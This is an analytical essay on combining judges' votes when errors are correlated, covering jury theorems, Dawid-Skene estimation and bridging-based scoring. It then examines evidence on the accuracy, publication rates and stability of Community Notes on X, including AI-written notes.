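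Judges' votes may not be independent even if the judges never speak to each other. The encyclopedia entry explains that their votes can be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence, a shared way of framing the problem, or a hot and noisy room. In a debate, every judge reads the same transcript, so a misleading transcript can mislead them all even if they are kept apart and can't copy each other.

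One repair is to assume independence only among cases with the same common causes. This is plausible, but the theorem then also requires judges to be right more often than wrong in every such group of cases, including those where the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann requires only that judges are competent more often than they are incompetent. Majorities still become more accurate as the number of judges grows, but their accuracy approaches a limit below certainty. That limit is the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If the transcript misleads everyone in 10% of cases, adding judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

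A camp's prior is a common cause too. Suppose again that $c$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 0.3, and that a very large panel is drawn from a single camp. Its majority is right exactly when the camp's prior is right. If the prior is right on half of the questions, so is the majority, even though each judge is right on 60% of them.

In a 1989 model of such dependence by Boland and colleagues, each judge copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into covariance and correlation, the measures that other jury theorems use. In the simplest version, where the leader is as accurate as everyone else and each follower copies with probability $r$, the votes of two followers have a correlation of $r^2$. The correlation of 0.12 between judges from the same camp is therefore equivalent to each copying a common leader about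 35% of the time. With $w$ at 0.3 instead of 0.6, the correlation is 0.375 and the equivalent copying rate is 61%.

Ladha's 1992 jury theorem, restated in *More, better or different?* (2024), allows dependent votes. Theorems of this type require a minimum level of competence and a limit on how correlated the votes are. According to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), the average correlation must not be too high, because extra voters who all vote the same way add little. Choosing judges from opposed camps lowers the average correlation because negative correlations between camps offset the positive ones within them.

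For a large panel, this suggests an alternative to the concurrence rule, a majority vote in which both camps have the same number of votes. With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.3, about 60% of such a panel votes for the truth, so a big enough panel is nearly always right. If the concurrence rule is applied to the two camps' majorities instead, it never issues a verdict, because one camp votes 90% for the truth and the other votes 70% against it, so the majorities always disagree. If shared errors also occur, the rule issues verdicts only in those cases, and those verdicts are wrong.

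The balanced vote can fail when one camp is more stubborn than the other. Suppose the stubborn camp has $c$ = 1 and $w$ = 0.1, and the more open-minded camp has $c$ = 0.7 and $w$ = 0.6. Judges in both camps are better than chance on average. But when the truth is uncongenial to the stubborn camp, only 10% of that camp and 70% of the other vote for it. This is 40% of the panel, so the balanced vote is wrong every time. The two majorities disagree in these cases, so the concurrence rule abstains. Which rule is better depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is compared with a missing one, and on whether the camps hold their beliefs equally firmly.

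Taking a majority vote within each camp before comparing the camps helps when judges in the opposed camp are right more than half the time. With $c$ = 0.9, $w$ = 0.6 and three judges per camp, the two majorities agree in 64% of cases (coverage) and are right in 98% of those (precision), and both figures are higher than without pooling. If $w$ is below one half, pooling makes the opposed camp wrong more often and reduces coverage.

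### Estimating how reliable each judge is

All of these rules leave out information about individual judges. Another approach estimates each judge's error rates from their votes and weights the votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several observers answer the same question about a patient and nobody knows the true answer.

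Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, typically the majority's. It compares each judge's votes with these answers to estimate how often the judge gives each response when a given answer is true. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Truth discovery*, a family of methods for combining conflicting data sources, uses the same circular reasoning. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) gives the example of three sources on Barack Obama's birthplace, only one of which lists Hawaii. A majority vote cannot pick Hawaii, but a truth-discovery method can if that source has been reliable about other people.

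The Dawid-Skene model gives each judge a separate error rate for each true answer, so, like $c$ and $w$, it lets a judge's accuracy depend on which answer is true. This helps when judges make one kind of error more often than another. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three votes per item, Dawid-Skene was right 88.1% of the time and majority vote 79.4%. Weighting annotators by overall reliability did not improve on majority vote, because a single weight per annotator cannot distinguish between the two kinds of error.

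The model's key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that judges' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. Under this assumption, any agreement beyond chance must come from judges responding to the truth. If they agree because they share a belief, the model can output that belief as the true answer.

The two-judge model shows when this happens. Suppose many judges from two equally large camps answer many questions, and write +1 for one answer to each question and −1 for the other. Let $T$ be the true answer and $B$ the answer that the first camp favours, which makes $-B$ the second camp's favourite. If the order of the answers is arbitrary and each camp's prior is right half the time, a judge's average vote is

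$$(c+w-1)\,T \;\pm\; (c-w)\,B$$

with a plus sign for judges in the first camp and a minus sign for those in the second. The truth pulls on the votes with strength $c+w-1$, and belief with strength $c-w$. The pull of the truth is positive exactly when agreement between opposed judges is informative. But it is stronger than the pull of belief only if $w$ is above one half.

With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.6, the strengths are 0.5 for truth and 0.3 for belief, so an algorithm that looks for the strongest common pattern finds the truth. With $w$ = 0.3, they are 0.2 for truth and 0.6 for belief. Every judge is still right 60% of the time, but if the algorithm takes the first camp's beliefs as the true answers, members of that camp appear to be right 80% of the time and members of the other camp 20%. These figures predict individual votes much better than assuming that every judge is right 60% of the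 time. The algorithm then counts the second camp's votes as evidence for the opposite answers, and its own answers are right on only half of the questions. Which camp's beliefs it adopts may depend on the starting guess or on which camp is slightly larger.

The concurrence rule still works in this situation because it uses the camps' beliefs as a known source of error instead of estimating the truth and the judges' quality together. When a doubter and a believer agree, they are right 79% of the time.

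Dawid-Skene did worse than majority vote on one of Kohli's real datasets. The nine models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On this set of 1,000 items, majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and Dawid-Skene 70.7%. Kohli attributes this to correlated errors, which can lead the algorithm to misestimate the judges' error rates. The differences were small on the other datasets, and Dawid-Skene was ahead on one of them, by 89.5% to 88.7%. Weights based on the judges' true accuracy, which nobody would know in practice, barely helped either.

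Dawid-Skene produces a single answer even when there is no single right one. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared the method's output with the full spread of opinion among annotators and found a poor match, which the paper attributes to what the method is designed to do, not to a malfunction.

One remedy is to model the other influences explicitly. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the scores of language-model judges into a quality factor and several confounders, such as a common taste for long answers. The mathematics doesn't identify which factor is quality. By default, *CARE* uses the one behind the strongest shared variation, on the assumption that confounders are usually weaker or affect only some of the judges. Across 12 benchmarks, this method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining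 scores. In the example with $w$ = 0.3, however, the default would select belief rather than quality.

Community Notes makes the opposite choice with much the same mathematics. Wojcik and colleagues set its penalties to favour viewpoint over the note intercept when explaining ratings. This suits a population in which belief affects ratings more than truth does. It works because belief moves the opposing camps' ratings in opposite directions, while truth moves them in the same direction.

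A shared error also moves opposed judges in the same direction. Neither the note intercept nor a quality factor can show whether something persuades everyone because it is true or because it is well made. Scoring raters by how well they match the final verdict doesn't show this either. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this practice treats consensus as a stand-in for truth. It proposes weighting raters by how stable their ratings are after allowing for the note and the rater's habits and viewpoint, so that a consistent dissenter keeps their influence. That removes the penalty for disagreeing, but a rater who falls for the same trick every time also has stable ratings, and so keeps their influence too.

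Information from outside the votes can distinguish the two cases. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items with human ratings where their default may fail, and a debate experiment can use questions whose answers the researchers know. With 10% shared errors, 200 such questions would produce about 124 joint verdicts, enough to estimate precision to within roughly 7 percentage points and distinguish 78% from 93%. The estimate applies to other questions only if the judges are as easy to fool on them. This is hardest to establish for questions nobody can check, which are the ones debate is meant for.

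## How accurate the published notes are

Ratings alone can't show whether a published note is true, so someone outside the system has to check. Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter first ran surveys to test whether notes changed readers' minds and whether readers of both parties found them helpful. Other researchers have since checked accuracy by comparing notes, or the posts they were attached to, with the judgments of medical experts, professional fact-checkers and an AI model.

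### The Birdwatch surveys

The surveys used stratified random samples of Twitter users and excluded anyone who took part in Birdwatch. After a pilot, the second wave in December 2021 had 7,387 respondents and the third in April 2022 had 15,935. Every respondent saw a tweet that Birdwatch contributors had annotated. A control group saw only the tweet, while a treatment group also saw the note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a statement summarizing the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and the note and rated how helpful the note was.

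For wave two, the researchers started with 75 recent notes that at least one of eight ranking algorithms had placed in the top 20%, and kept 38 after removing some, such as notes on deleted tweets. Respondents who saw any of these notes were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than the control group. Notes that would have been selected under the old supermajority rule had the same effect, so requiring 84% approval did not select more persuasive notes. Notes chosen by matrix factorization reduced agreement by 41%. Compared with the baseline methods, they also raised perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans.

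The reductions in agreement are relative. If 40 of 100 people believe a claim without a note, a 41% reduction leaves about 24 believers.

Wave three used 46 new notes, and the reduction was about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The smaller effect has at least two possible explanations. The researchers had used wave two to choose among the algorithms, so chance probably inflated the winner's result in that wave. They had also set the minimum score for wave three below the publication threshold, so some of the notes may have been weaker than those Twitter would have shown. 26% is probably the safer estimate. But wave three included only notes that the new algorithm scored highly, so the evidence that this algorithm beats supermajority voting comes from the 38 notes of wave two.

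These results measure the notes' persuasiveness and appeal, not their accuracy. The survey counts respondents as better informed if they reject the tweet's claim after reading the note, even if the tweet is true and the note is wrong. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes aren't guaranteed to meet a minimum standard of accuracy. In their experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts, but this doesn't measure accuracy either.

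The researchers found a persuasive effect when they asked whether respondents agreed with the tweet's claim, but no substantial or significant effect when they asked whether the tweet was accurate. They speculate that many people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. Later research has also studied persuasion. *Trust the crowd*, for example, compares crowdsourced and expert fact-checks by how much they reduce confidence in misinformation.

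### Medical experts on vaccine notes

The most direct evidence of accuracy comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by researchers at the University of California San Diego. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the team drew a random sample of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Before resolving their disagreements, they agreed on the accuracy of 96% of the notes. Given the sample size, the true share of accurate notes on this subject is probably between 94% and 99%.

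The reviewers also judged that 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as news stories, and 7% relied on blogs, tabloids and similar sources.

The subject probably made high accuracy easier. About half of the notes dealt with side effects and another 37% with conspiracy theories. *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, a Sensible Medicine article by members of the research team, attributes the result partly to the notes' focus on clear factual errors, such as the claim that vaccines contain 5G chips. Contributors don't need much expertise to correct that claim, and any expert can confirm the correction. Notes about a disputed economic forecast or a politician's motives might be less accurate.

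The sample also seems to have contained only published notes. The Washington Times (2024) describes the 657 notes the researchers found as "appended" to vaccine-related posts. CIDRAP reports that 1.4% of 45,783 notes mentioned these vaccines, roughly the same number. Contributors wrote about 365,000 notes in 2023, according to yearly counts in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), so the 45,783 can't be all the notes they proposed.

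In December 2025, *Community Notes*, a paper on how much the programme depends on professional fact-checkers, still stated only that helpful notes tend to be accurate "at least in some domains", and cited a single study from 2024.

### Comparisons with professional fact-checkers

In *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022), Saeed, Traub and colleagues compared Birdwatch notes with professional verdicts on a broader range of subjects, including politics. They collected the notes written up to September 2021 and paid crowdworkers to match the tweets with a database of 76,769 fact-checks, which gave 2,208 matched tweets with 3,043 notes. The writer of each note labels the tweet as either misleading or not misleading. Where the professionals had given a clear verdict, the label agreed with it on 2,022 notes and disagreed on 449, an agreement rate of 82%.

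That rate is less impressive than it looks, because the fact-checkers had found most of the matched claims false. If every note had called its tweet misleading, 88% of the labels would have agreed with the fact-checkers. Contributors called the tweet misleading in 92% of the notes matched to a false claim and 87% of those matched to a true or mostly true one, so the label barely helps to tell which kind of claim a note was matched to.

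Some of the apparent mistakes come from how tweets were matched to fact-checks. One contributor correctly confirmed that the Parkland school shooting was real, but the crowdworkers had matched the tweet to a fact-check of the opposite claim, so the correct label counted as a disagreement. Other tweets contain several claims, and the contributor and the fact-checker examined different ones. When Saeed and colleagues checked 75 tweets that had a matching fact-check, the crowdworkers had found the right one for 63. People also rarely write notes on tweets they don't object to, which raises the share of "misleading" labels regardless of the tweets' accuracy.

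A smaller comparison didn't depend on matching because fact-checkers examined the tweets themselves. MIT Sloan reports that Martel, Allen and Rand gave professional fact-checkers 57 tweets that Birdwatch contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag in 86% of cases. This is a lenient test, since only one fact-checker had to agree. The study also didn't check the text of the notes, which can be wrong about why a tweet is misleading.

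How much agreement to expect from notes also depends on how often professionals agree with each other. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims that both had examined and found only one conflicting verdict after adjusting for minor differences in their rating scales. Both organisations had chosen to publish on these claims, so the set may contain few unclear cases. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren describe, three hired fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time on 188 posts that users had asked AI assistants about. They could also answer "uncertain", which makes agreement less likely.

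Raters' objections to a note's sources can be partisan. Saeed and colleagues could compare the raters' majority view of the sources with professional journalists' scores for 656 notes. In 238 of them, most raters called the sources low-quality but the journalists scored them highly. Most of these notes corrected claims about US politics or Covid-19. One note replied to a tweet calling Joe Biden president "in name only" and cited PolitiFact and AP News, which the journalists scored 100 and 95 out of 100. Twelve of its 14 raters called these sources unreliable. The problem also appears after the pilot's early months. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) lists notes that cite fact-checking organisations but drew complaints about missing or unreliable sources. Still, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that citing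 unbiased sources generally helps a note's rating.

The data from Saeed and colleagues predate bridging, the requirement that a note win support across opposing camps. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) dates Twitter's announcement of the rule to March 3, 2022. The comparison by Saeed and colleagues therefore describes what contributors wrote, before notes were selected for cross-camp support.

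### Does the rule select accurate notes?

The *JAMA* result can't show how much the bridging rule contributes to accuracy, though it is often taken as support for the rule. If experts also found 97% of the unpublished vaccine notes accurate, the accuracy would be due to the people who wrote the notes, and the rule would have selected for something else, such as tone. If they found only 70% of the unpublished notes accurate, the rule would have filtered out many errors. Testing this requires experts to rate published and unpublished notes on the same subjects, preferably without knowing which are which. No such study appears to exist.

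For persuasion, the wave-two survey did make such a comparison, between the notes chosen by matrix factorization and a wider pool. The closest equivalent for truth is the study by Wack and Warren. They collected posts from January and February 2026 under which users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, whether the post was true. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these posts. Wack and Warren then checked which posts had a note calling them misleading, and whether X displayed it. The shares below are calculated from their figures.

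| Posts that users asked Grok about | Approximate number | Share Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| All with a true or false verdict | 19,042 | 49% |
| With a critical note written but none displayed | 2,530 | 67% |
| With a critical note displayed | 800 | 81% |

Displayed notes are more often attached to false posts than undisplayed notes are, as expected if the scoring rule favours accurate notes. But contributors do more to separate false posts from true ones than the raters and the scoring rule do. Contributors were 2.5 times as likely to write a critical note on a post that Grok judged false as on one it judged true. Among posts with such notes, X was 1.8 times as likely to display one if Grok had judged the post false rather than true.

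These figures are about posts, and a note can be accurate even if the post's main claim is true. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true. Of these notes, 57% called the central claim false, directly contradicting Grok. Another 37% accepted the facts but objected to the framing, added missing context, corrected a detail or pointed out that the claim was out of date. Grok judged the post true in 19% of displayed cases, but that figure overstates how often the notes were wrong, at least by Grok's standard.

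Grok also makes mistakes. Wack and Warren used a second AI system, Perplexity, to check a sample, and it confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. In the earlier study with 188 posts, an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. If Grok's mistakes are unrelated to the notes, they shrink the measured difference between displayed and undisplayed notes, so the real difference is larger than 14 percentage points.

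But Grok's mistakes and the notes' mistakes may be related. Grok usually replies within about a minute, whereas the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note already had one when the first user asked Grok, so Grok is unlikely to have simply repeated displayed notes. However, raters could have read Grok's public answer before they voted, and some of the agreement between Grok and the notes might come from raters trusting Grok.

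Political posts are similar to the rest by this measure. X displayed a note on 5.5% of the political posts that Grok judged false and on 1.3% of those it judged true. Given how often Grok judged political posts true, this implies that about 80% of the political posts with a displayed note were false. For health the same calculation gives only 72%, although it covers few posts and includes notes that add context to true claims. This is far below the 97% in the *JAMA* study, which illustrates how much the result depends on how accuracy is judged. The topic figures don't separate undisplayed critical notes by Grok's verdict, so they can't show whether the rule selects notes as well in politics as elsewhere.

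Raw approval is a weak guide to truth in the same data. Raters called critical notes helpful 54.7% of the time on posts that Grok judged false and 47.8% on posts it judged true. Contributors also write notes that defend a post as accurate, which X collects ratings for but never displays. Raters called these notes helpful slightly more often when Grok disagreed with them, 62.2% of the time on posts it judged false and 58.6% on posts it judged true. These are shares of votes before any adjustment for viewpoint, so the bridging score may be a better guide to truth. This is hard to test on the defending notes, because they can't reach helpful status whatever their score.

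The supermajority rule did not clearly select for accuracy either. When Saeed and colleagues applied the 84% threshold to their matched tweets, 533 tweets remained, and 333 notes had a label that agreed with the professionals. If each tweet contributes one note, the agreement rate is 62%, compared with 68% for the majority label on all 2,208 tweets. Both rates count claims that the professionals could not settle as disagreements. The comparison is rough because the paper counts tweets in one place and notes in another, and because the public code for the score left out part of Twitter's method.

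Other evidence shows that the rule holds back some accurate notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024) examined 283 misleading posts about that year's US election and found that X did not display accurate notes correcting 209 of them, or 74%, according to Fortune (2024). The center counted a note as accurate if it agreed with outside fact-checking sites, cited sources and explained what was wrong with the post, according to The Washington Times (2024). The center says it runs public campaigns and advocates policy, so it isn't a neutral judge of the platform. Its result concerns the rule's coverage, and shows nothing about selection without a count of the inaccurate notes the rule held back on the same posts.

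### Averaging a balanced panel

A politically mixed group may not need a bridging rule to judge accuracy well. In a 2021 study that Wojcik and colleagues cite, Allen, Arechar, Pennycook and Rand asked ordinary people to rate the accuracy of news headlines. The ratings of small, politically balanced groups predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true or false. The groups didn't have to agree across party lines, so every headline got a score.

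Such panels avoid two difficulties of Community Notes. Researchers can ask participants about their politics instead of using an algorithm to infer their camps. Researchers also decide who rates which headline, whereas contributors on X choose what to rate. *Trust the crowd* also doubts that X's contributors are representative, citing research that participation in fact-checking on X is concentrated among heavy users who follow partisan outlets on several sides.

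Requiring both camps to agree might make verdicts more accurate but leave some questions unanswered. Suppose a panel in the two-camp model has five judges from each camp, again with $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.6. If all votes count equally and a coin decides ties, the panel answers every question and is right 96% of the time. If it instead issues a verdict only when the majorities of both camps agree, it answers 68% of the questions and is right on 99.6% of those.

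This advantage disappears if all ten judges make the same error on 10% of the questions. The simple majority is then right 87% of the time. The rule that requires agreement produces a verdict on only 71% of the questions and is right on 86% of those.

How often real panels share errors has to be measured, and the studies of lay judges that Wojcik and colleagues review have mixed results. One found that a large enough panel of informed laypeople could outperform three expert journalists. Another found that even well-informed crowds with algorithmic help did worse than professional fact-checkers. Researchers could compare the two rules directly by giving one balanced panel a set of claims with known answers and scoring the same votes under each rule. Allen and colleagues had nearly everything this requires, including the fact-checkers' verdicts.

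## How many notes are never published, and why

About one note in ten reaches helpful status, but the figure depends on which notes researchers count. Notes with very few ratings almost never reach that status, so leaving them out raises the rate.

Four recent analyses count different sets of notes. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses X's public data of June 14, 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, covers four weeks of June 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers February to May 2026. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) uses older notes but records whether X had ever displayed each one, even if it later disappeared.

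| Source | Notes counted | Share with helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues | 437,396 notes, late 2022 to mid-2024 | 10.0% at some point, 7.0% without losing it |
| Andreou and Sirivianos | 2.33 million notes with at least 5 ratings | 10.85% |
| De and colleagues | Human-written notes, February to May 2026 | 9.0% |
| Miller and colleagues | Human-written notes from June 2026 that had at least 10 ratings or a helpful or not-helpful status | 10.4% |

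The last denominator leaves out notes with fewer than 10 ratings. Across all writers, 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had that few. If the same were true of human-written notes, including them would lower the rate from 10.4% to about 5%. The real figure is probably higher, because human-written notes attract more ratings than AI-written ones. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of helpful notes had been broadly falling since May 2024.

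The rate per post is higher, because a post can have several notes and needs only one to pass. In Chuai and colleagues' data, 15% of posts with a proposed note (35,265 of 233,908) displayed one at some point. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) put the share at 12.5% of about 738,000 posts in October 2024, but they also write that 91% never show a note, which would imply 9%. The share is higher among posts that draw attention. In Wack and Warren's study of posts that users asked Grok about, 24% of those with a critical note displayed one.

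Publication is slow compared with the spread of posts. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median of 18.1 hours from a post's creation to the display of its note, and an average of 6.25 hours for a post to collect half its reposts. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measures from when the note is written and reports a median of 6.2 hours to helpful status and a mean of 21.7. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours until the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reach a verdict, helpful or not, so more than half of the wait passes before raters have a note to rate.

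### Too few ratings, poor notes and divided raters

A note may remain undecided because few people rated it, because it is mediocre, or because the camps disagree about it.

Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs 10 ratings to become helpful and 5 to become not helpful. In the June 2026 data, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, so they had no real chance of publication, whatever their quality. Contributors can write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees, and nobody has to rate those notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) also found that contributors concentrate on a small share of the content. The other 46% of undecided notes had 10 ratings or more, so a lack of ratings doesn't explain every undecided note. *Beyond the Crowd* nevertheless attributes all of the 87.9% of health notes that never leave "needs more ratings" to a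 lack of ratings, which is a natural way to read the label.

Some notes fail because raters on both sides dislike them. In Miller and colleagues' restricted count, 9.0% of human-written notes ended up as not helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) analysed the reasons people tick when they rate a note "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". For human-written notes, raters cited missing key points in 39% of these ratings on average, opinion or speculation in 27%, and missing or unreliable sources in 27%. They called the note incorrect in only 23%. Raters can tick several reasons, and partisans may tick "incorrect" for a note they merely dislike, so these shares are at best a rough guide to quality.

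Division between opposing groups of raters matters most for notes with many ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 18.3% of notes with at least 50 ratings. To measure division, they fitted the Community Notes model with two factors for each rater and note instead of one. The first factor follows left-right politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. X published 71.5% of notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters on either factor. It published only 0.45% of notes that divided raters politically but not over trust in institutions.

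This contrast arises partly because the same ratings determine both how divisive a note looks and whether it passes. Displaying a note also attracts more ratings, so published notes are more common among heavily rated ones. Still, the figures suggest that most well-rated notes fail because raters disagree rather than because too few people rate them.

A researcher running an AI debate can avoid a shortage of ratings by assigning judges from both camps to every question. Disagreement between the camps would still leave questions undecided, but the 10% rate on X can't be used to estimate how many.

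### Good notes that stay hidden

Nobody seems to have measured what share of all unpublished notes is accurate, but evidence from particular sets of posts suggests that many are. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found accurate but undisplayed notes on most of the misleading election posts it examined. Grok also judged most of Wack and Warren's posts with an undisplayed critical note to be false, so the note writers were often right to object to the post, even if their notes were not always good.

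*Supernotes* suggests that valuable notes go unpublished either because they contain the right facts but sound partisan, or because the necessary context is split across several notes. Both problems should be worse in politics, and publication rates do differ widely by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into topics by keyword and measured how far the average note in each topic lies from the political centre.

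| Topic | Share published | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Crypto | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| Covid-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

A note about a scam is four times as likely to be published as one about immigration. The keywords used to identify topics favoured English and matched only 21% of the notes, but the rest had a similar overall publication rate (10.4%). The rates don't show whether notes about immigration are worse or just more divisive. Medical reviewers found published vaccine notes highly accurate, yet X publishes only about one in eleven notes on Covid-19 and vaccines.

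Comparisons between countries mostly rely on language. *Community Notes*, the December 2025 paper on professional fact-checkers, reports that an average of 10.9% of notes reached helpful status in languages with over 1,000 notes, and 7.3% in languages with 100 to 999. The number of notes doesn't by itself determine the rate, since Polish and Dutch each had over 1,000 notes but rates of only 5.8% and 6.9%. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none that reached helpful status.

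Much of this gap may come from the number of ratings. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted the Greek publication rate to match the worldwide distribution of ratings per note, it rose to 11.7%, slightly above the overall rate. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after adjustment, at 9.3%. The adjustment can overcorrect, because notes get more ratings once they are published. They also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study of 13 countries, which found that the system leaves too much polarizing content without notes around elections. More ratings would not solve that problem if the camps disagree.

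### Notes that disappear after publication

X keeps updating a note's score after displaying it, so a published note can lose its status and disappear. This happened to 13,202 (30.2%) of the 43,782 displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues studied. The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other posts, about 17% higher for notes on health posts, and about 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes were also more likely to disappear if the post's author was verified or had many followers.

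To see what changes when a note is displayed, the researchers counted ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after it appeared. They also compared each rater's past ratings with the note writer's to identify raters with similar or opposed views. The comparison used a version of matrix factorization with 200 factors per person.

The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note appeared, with a jump of 17% for notes that stayed up and 90% for those that later disappeared. For the notes that later disappeared, helpful votes minus unhelpful votes then rose by 0.298 per interval among similar raters but fell by 0.083 among opposed raters. The fall is equivalent to about one extra vote against the note every three hours. Opposed raters cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight-hour window, but their disapproval counts heavily against a note under the bridging rule.

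When the researchers ran the scorer again without the opposed raters' votes, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that notes disappear more because of partisan or strategic rating than because of poor quality. In support of this, opposed raters turned particularly against notes that cited high-quality sources. But removing a note's critics would raise the score of a bad note too, and the researchers didn't check the notes' accuracy. Opposed raters may also be the people most likely to notice a real mistake, which is a reason to consult them.

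Chance could explain some of the reversals, because a score based on few ratings is unstable. The data end in mid-2024, before Community Notes began waiting longer to display notes, so the reversal rate may be lower today.

### What requests from users changed

Since July 2024, X users with a verified phone number have been able to request a note on a post. When Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the feature in *Request a Note*, five requests were enough to alert "top writers", contributors with a strong writing record. By May 2025, users had made 5.9 million requests on 2.4 million posts, but only 6.3% of those posts had reached five requests.

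The researchers analysed 98,685 English posts on which users had requested a note. Contributors had proposed notes on 53.6% of them. According to the paper's introduction, requests led to the notes on 12.1% of the annotated posts, or about 6.5% of all the posts analysed. The abstract instead gives the figure as 12% of all requested posts. By either count, contributors would have written most of the notes without a request.

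Requests shifted writers' attention towards politics, but requested political posts were still less likely to get a note than other requested posts. Notes prompted by requests scored as more helpful and less divisive than other notes. The researchers attribute this partly to top writers tending to choose the more misleading posts. A request can direct a good writer to a post, but the note still needs ratings from both camps.

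### Notes rewritten for both camps

Another way to raise coverage is to keep the publication rule but write notes that more people will accept. De, Bakker and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Supernotes, which combine several undecided notes on a post into one. A language model drafts 100 candidates. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings predicts how a random sample of real contributors would rate each draft, and the Community Notes method turns the predicted ratings into a note intercept. The system discards drafts that contain opinion, biased language or links absent from the original notes, and picks the highest-scoring remaining draft.

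In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They rated it more helpful than a plain AI summary of the same notes 61.5% of the time, so the simulated jury improved on summarizing alone. However, the participants were recruited for the experiment and were not contributors on X, and the experiment doesn't show how many more posts would have displayed a note.

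### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Anyone can operate an AI writer, but it must first pass automatic quality checks, and its daily limit on notes then depends on its *hit rate*. This is the number of its helpful notes minus the number of its unhelpful ones, divided by the number of its notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

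The largest AI writer is Miller and colleagues' Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. It saves ratings by avoiding posts unlikely to get a helpful note and by deleting its own notes early, sometimes after only three ratings, if a model predicts they will fail.

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86%. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as adding to human ones, and 42% of posts with a helpful note in June had no note proposed by a human. But some of those posts might have received a human note if the AI had not written one first. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of helpful notes in September 2026, everyone else produced 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times the September 2025 total, or 11% less. AI writers may therefore have displaced some human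 work, although human output could also have fallen for other reasons.

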